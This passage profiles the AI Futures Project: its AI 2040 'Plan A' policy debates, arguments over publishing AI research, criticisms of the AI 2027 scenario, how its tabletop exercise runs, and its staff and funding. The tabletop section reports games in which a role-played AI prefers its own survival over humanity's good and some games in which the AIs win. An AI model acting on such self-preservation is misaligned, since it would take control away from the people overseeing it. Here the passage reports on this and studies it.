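He has also changed his mind about the first step. By the end of July 2026, less than three weeks after the release, he thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argued that Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that slowing the Americans would slow China too. Larsen had listed a similar plan among the serious alternatives the day after the release. The plan largely answers the objection that China would refuse at the outset, but it works only while Chinese developers depend on American progress.

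A reader of the launch post on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that an American government frightened enough to make this deal would probably also take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario does not consider. This is a serious gap because the plan relies on many competing companies to stop any one of them from becoming too powerful.

### Whether all AI research should be public

Publishing AI research is the most radical part of the plan. Outsiders could see almost everything a company's own researchers see, including training code and experimental results. Customers' data would stay private, and nobody would have direct access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI.

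Ajeya Cotra of METR assessed the idea on Planned Obsolescence. She had just spent months on a report for METR about the risk of AI companies losing control of their models. METR had to justify each question in advance, the companies could remove what they liked from the answers, and for months only a handful of METR's staff could discuss the full material. If research were public, scientists could look for problems they had not thought to ask about. Rules would also be much easier to enforce, because researchers at rival companies could see when someone broke them. Anthropic's cuts to METR's November report support her case.

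Cotra does not expect governments to go that far, because AI companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She thinks a limited system of outside auditors is more likely, and she is optimistic about how much it could achieve. She has a stake in that system because METR is helping to build it, but she still says it would be worse than full openness.

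Publishing everything would include publishing dangerous discoveries. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement argued that researchers would probably find a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, making controls on data centres useless. They wanted governments to restrict AI research as they restrict military radar. Defenders of the plan replied that it tries to slow the discovery of better methods. One author added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules with enough political support. Another commenter noted that if only the two governments knew about such a method, each could use it in secret.

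That last point is a good argument against secrecy, but it doesn't make openness safe. As a reader on the Alignment Forum pointed out, nobody can take published research back. This fits badly with the plan's own principle of keeping progress reversible, because published methods would still be known even if a government destroyed the data centres.

Other critics would rather limit the number of chips. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the extra chips that Plan A allows "dry tinder", because companies could quickly use them to race if the deal failed. Larsen is interested in a version that mainly limits chips instead of methods, and concedes it would be easier to enforce than his own.

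### Whether policymakers will take it seriously

A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum could not tell who the document was for. The commenter said politicians have never heard of some of its ideas, such as "acausal trade" (cooperation between parties that cannot communicate), and suspected that much of it was too "out there" to persuade them.

The authors expected this. Alexander says they moved the material on dividing up the galaxies from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement because they worried about how officials in Washington would react. More broadly, they argue that a crisis can make strange ideas respectable, so someone should have a detailed plan ready beforehand. AI 2027 found readers despite its strangeness, including Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox. But a politician could read that forecast merely out of curiosity,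 and AI 2040 depends on politicians acting on it.

That takes political skill, which Neel Nanda thought the team lacked when he suggested in 2025 that it hire an experienced lobbyist. It has since added Nicole Sanna, who has a master's degree in public policy and management, and Lauren Mangla, who has interned in New York City policy and government. Neither appears to be a lobbyist, based on the AI Futures Project's staff page. AI 2040 drew on consultations with policymakers and national security experts, and Kokotajlo has since testified to the Senate. Larsen still wrote after the release that "we're much more knowledgeable about AI than the politics of AI". He asked outside experts to work out how the Chinese Communist Party would respond to the deal, and whether an easier version could keep most of its benefits.

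## What do Scott Alexander, Jonas Vollmer and the operations staff do?

Scott Alexander had a large readership long before AI 2027. He writes Astral Codex Ten and earlier wrote Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with people who worry about AI. From October 2024 he volunteered part-time on the scenario's writing and publicity. In its credits, the AI Futures Project joked that "the fun parts of the text are his". Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had not done most of the writing and publicity.

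When the scenario came out, Alexander and Kokotajlo promoted it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Alexander compared himself to a concerned Hollywood actor who sits beside a famine expert so that his fame will get people to listen to the expert. Within a few weeks, 166,000 people had watched the interview and almost a million had visited the scenario's website, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues.

Alexander also wrote or co-wrote several posts for the project's blog. He said on Astral Codex Ten that he would probably publish most of his AI writing on the project's blog for a while, because he could draw on the team's expertise. One post was about whether METR's time horizons were doubling faster than every seven months, METR's headline figure. A few days later, OpenAI's newest models matched the faster trend.

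Another post answered critics of AI 2027. The technology writer Azeem Azhar had warned that American tariffs could raise the cost of an AI data centre by 15–17%. Alexander and the team replied that the computing power used to train the largest AIs was growing about fourfold a year, so tariffs might delay AGI by a few months at most. If anything, this overstated the delay, since at that rate a 17% loss of computing power takes less than two months to make up.

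Alexander wrote less for AI 2040, though he calls the difference one of degree. He said on Astral Codex Ten that he and the team left him off the author list partly for that reason and partly to give him "more latitude to discuss it" with less bad publicity.

In his launch post, he argues that Plan A should appeal to people who want faster AI, because its slowed-down world still cures cancer by 2035 and has triple-digit economic growth. He admits that nobody else on the team seemed very interested in this. They asked him to stress that the plan is provisional, and that they would recommend a slower or faster pace if their calculations changed. He also mentions that he recently recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring equipment the plan needs. The post is a clear introduction to Plan A, but it also advocates for the plan, and some of its arguments are his rather than the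 team's.

### Whether a good story makes a forecast too convincing

Turning research into a story means choosing a single outcome. AI 2027, for example, describes a training method called iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers let an AI think for a long time to get better answers, train a new version to reach those answers quickly, and repeat. The narrator says self-improvement had seen minor successes before, but in early 2027 "it's seeing huge returns".

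The matching research supplement, the takeoff forecast, gives an estimate instead. The researchers guessed that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help, then estimated how much AI would speed up the work and arrived at about a year.

Steve Newman, a critic of the forecast, objected that this requires nearly every part of AI research to speed up by a similar amount, because one slow part would hold back the rest. Ryan Greenblatt replied that AIs better than the best human researchers could do anything those researchers could, so no task would have to wait for people. But he agreed that a shortage of chips for experiments could be very important. The line about huge returns gives no sign of this disagreement.

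The credits don't show whether Alexander wrote that line. *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the same passage in accusing the scenario's authors of misrepresenting their sources. If the accusation is right, better prose would only have hidden the problem, and the researchers would share the blame.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom the team thanks for reviewing the text, made the broader objection in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He suspected that the team had described one nightmare vividly so that readers would find it plausible. He thought the scenario was masterful as vivid writing but "dead on arrival" as science, because it did not seriously analyse any alternatives.

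Psychologists call a closely related error the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. If a story has ten turning points, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have, the whole story has about an 11% chance.

Marcus also doubted that the team based its choice of scenario on a detailed mathematical estimate. This criticism is weaker, because the team had published simulations with a range of dates. But those simulations concern technology, and much of the plot depends on what presidents and company executives decide.

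The team gave its best answer in a reply to a reader called Yitzi, who had written an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion until the 2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues asked readers to imagine that a crash, a war and unrest each had a 30% chance. Each probably wouldn't happen, so none belongs in the single most likely story. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 66% (1 − 0.7³).

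This explains well why so little goes wrong for the AI companies in the first half of AI 2027. It also supports part of Marcus's complaint, because readers who mistake the most likely story for a typical one will expect AI too soon. The team did try to get alternatives written, and offered $2,500 for a high-quality one.

The same post announced a bet with the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, who thought AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Kulveit pays $800 in April 2028 if he is wrong and gets $100 if he is right, so the team needs only a one-in-nine chance of winning to break even. Whoever wrote that part of the post, probably Alexander, disagreed with Kokotajlo about the bet and complained that they were "basically giving money away to Jan". Taken literally, this means the writer thought the team's chance of winning was below one in nine. The complaint was partly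 a joke, but it suggests at least one person who worked on the scenario was less convinced by it than many of its readers.

The story has influenced at least one expert, Neel Nanda. In a comment on Vollmer's funding appeal, he called AI 2027 "scarily plausible" even though it was substantially faster than he predicted. He said it had made his thinking more concrete, for example about whether an AI would try to align its successor. Most readers should worry about Marcus's objection because, unlike Nanda, they have no forecast of their own to compare the story with.

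The team also uses stories to test policies. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), a post the team wrote while AI 2040 was in preparation, argues that many proposals for handling AGI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. Writing such a story is a sensible way to find flaws in a plan, but planners are poor judges of whether their own stories are plausible. The team's tabletop exercise partly avoids this problem by letting other people make the decisions.

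### How the tabletop exercise works

The exercise takes about four hours and needs 8 to 14 players. It begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the AI and is running its own copy. The AI Futures Project starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that is close to a robust prediction. It also doubts that governments would intervene in a major way before then, but expects them to consider extreme measures soon after.

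Each player takes a role, such as the American president, the leading company's chief executive or China, and tries to act as that person or government would. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, played the AI in one game. His account, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a dozen people taking part, including a White House chief of staff and a man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Someone from the project ran the game. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and Adler's AI became more capable as the game went on.

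Before playing, Adler rolled dice to find out what his AI valued. He got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. The dice reflect the team's view that nobody yet knows how to make an AI want what its developers intend.

Most games end with superintelligence. In some, governments act too slowly and the leading company ends up in control. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in world war.

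The team drew on more than a dozen of these games, with hundreds of players, when it wrote AI 2027. By spring 2025 it had run 30 to 35. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. Vollmer told donors that all new players came by word of mouth, and that two people had changed career plans after playing. He was preparing several games for senior officials in Washington that May and hoped to reach hundreds of people there by the end of the year.

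Later games have tried other assumptions. In one that resembled Plan A, a worried and unusually competent American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the worried and unusually competent country instead, and the AIs won. One game of each is very little evidence, but the results fit the plan's heavy reliance on American leadership.

The exercise doesn't test the team's timelines, because the AI in the standard game improves at the speed AI 2027 predicts. It is better evidence of how informed people might react to that speed. But players who hear about the game from satisfied friends probably take its premise more seriously than most officials would. Adler also points out that someone playing a superintelligence can only come up with plans a human could think of.

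The game is also expensive to run because an expert has to be in the room. Austin Chen of Manifund suggested an online version run by language models, or a board game. Vollmer replied that the team might work on both.

### The AI 2027 website and the team's partners

Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold of Lightcone designed and built the AI 2027 website, with help from Vollmer.

Chen had seen an early version and was "a bit unimpressed". He thought too many people had been involved in the writing and design. He found the finished site polished, and praised the team for showing people an early draft and then improving it. But he noticed that the team relied heavily on outsiders for writing (Alexander), design (Habryka) and podcasts (Patel). He thought this was working so far, but it was one of his reasons for wanting to hire people with those skills.

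The AI Futures Project's December 2026 staff page still lists no writer or designer. Alexander's smaller part in AI 2040 shows the risk of relying on a volunteer, who can decide to do less.

### Jonas Vollmer's career and role

Vollmer has degrees in medicine and economics. He co-founded and for a time ran the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that does AI safety research. According to his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, he also ran EA Funds, which makes grants from donors' money, and helped set up the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship programme for exceptional students. By 2025 he had spent 11 years founding and leading nonprofits.

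Jonas Vollmer handled communications and operations as chief operating officer. In the 2025 funding appeal, he told donors that they were betting on the team rather than on any particular project, then gave the probability that each possible project would become a priority.

| Possible project | Chance of becoming a priority in late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tabletop exercises | 50–75% |
| A recommended ending to AI 2027, with a policy playbook | 50–75% |
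| Frequent blog posts | 50–75% |
| Meetings with policymakers and media appearances | 50–75% |
| Other new endings, especially one with later dates | 25–50% |
| Better forecasts of timelines and takeoff | 25–50% |

Fundraisers rarely tell donors how likely they are to do what they propose. The group carried out at least one project from each half of the list. The recommended ending grew into AI 2040, and the better forecasts became the AI Futures Model.

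Vollmer's current connection with the group is unclear from the staff pages. He filed the final report on the group's Manifund grant around mid-2026, so he was probably still doing some work for it then.

### Macroscopic Ventures and its stake in Anthropic

While he was chief operating officer, Vollmer also helped manage Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. By July 2022, when it became Polaris Ventures, it had about $200 million, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million and lists the Center on Long-Term Risk among its past recipients. Macroscopic Ventures itself reports up to $100 million a year in grants and investments combined.

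Macroscopic was an early investor in Anthropic, whose models compete with OpenAI's. The EA Forum entry on Anthropic lists Macroscopic, under its original name, as an investor in the company's first two funding rounds. The first, announced in May 2021, raised $124 million (Anthropic, 2021), and the second raised $580 million. Jaan Tallinn, the AI Futures Project's most important named donor, led the first round and joined the second.

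When Alexander introduced the team in April 2025, he presented Macroscopic's investment in Anthropic as a qualification, a "more practical form of successful AI forecasting", and noted that Anthropic was by then worth $60 billion. The project named Macroscopic on its staff pages but did not mention the Anthropic shares there.

Readers should know about this investment, though it could bias the work in either direction. Forecasts of rapid progress may make AI companies look more valuable, and the team's November 2026 forecast relied heavily on evidence from Anthropic. But Plan A would require Anthropic to publish its research and stop improving its models for years, which would be bad for its shareholders. Vollmer is also not an author of the forecasts, and any profit would go to a nonprofit. None of this suggests that the investment influenced the results, but the project could have disclosed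 it by adding a line to its staff page.

### What Lauren Mangla and Nicole Sanna do now

Mangla, the managing director, manages the operations team and has taken on much of the work Vollmer used to do, including communications and the tabletop exercises. She previously helped decide on membership and events at Constellation, an AI safety research centre. Before that, she was executive director of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, an AI safety fellowship.

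Sanna, the chief of staff, leads operations and helps with communications, the press and other projects. Before joining, she built and managed operations systems at Sentinel Bio, EA Funds and the Atlas Fellowship. Vollmer had helped set up or run the last two.

Fundraising took up a good part of Vollmer's public work, but the December staff page does not list anyone as responsible for it.
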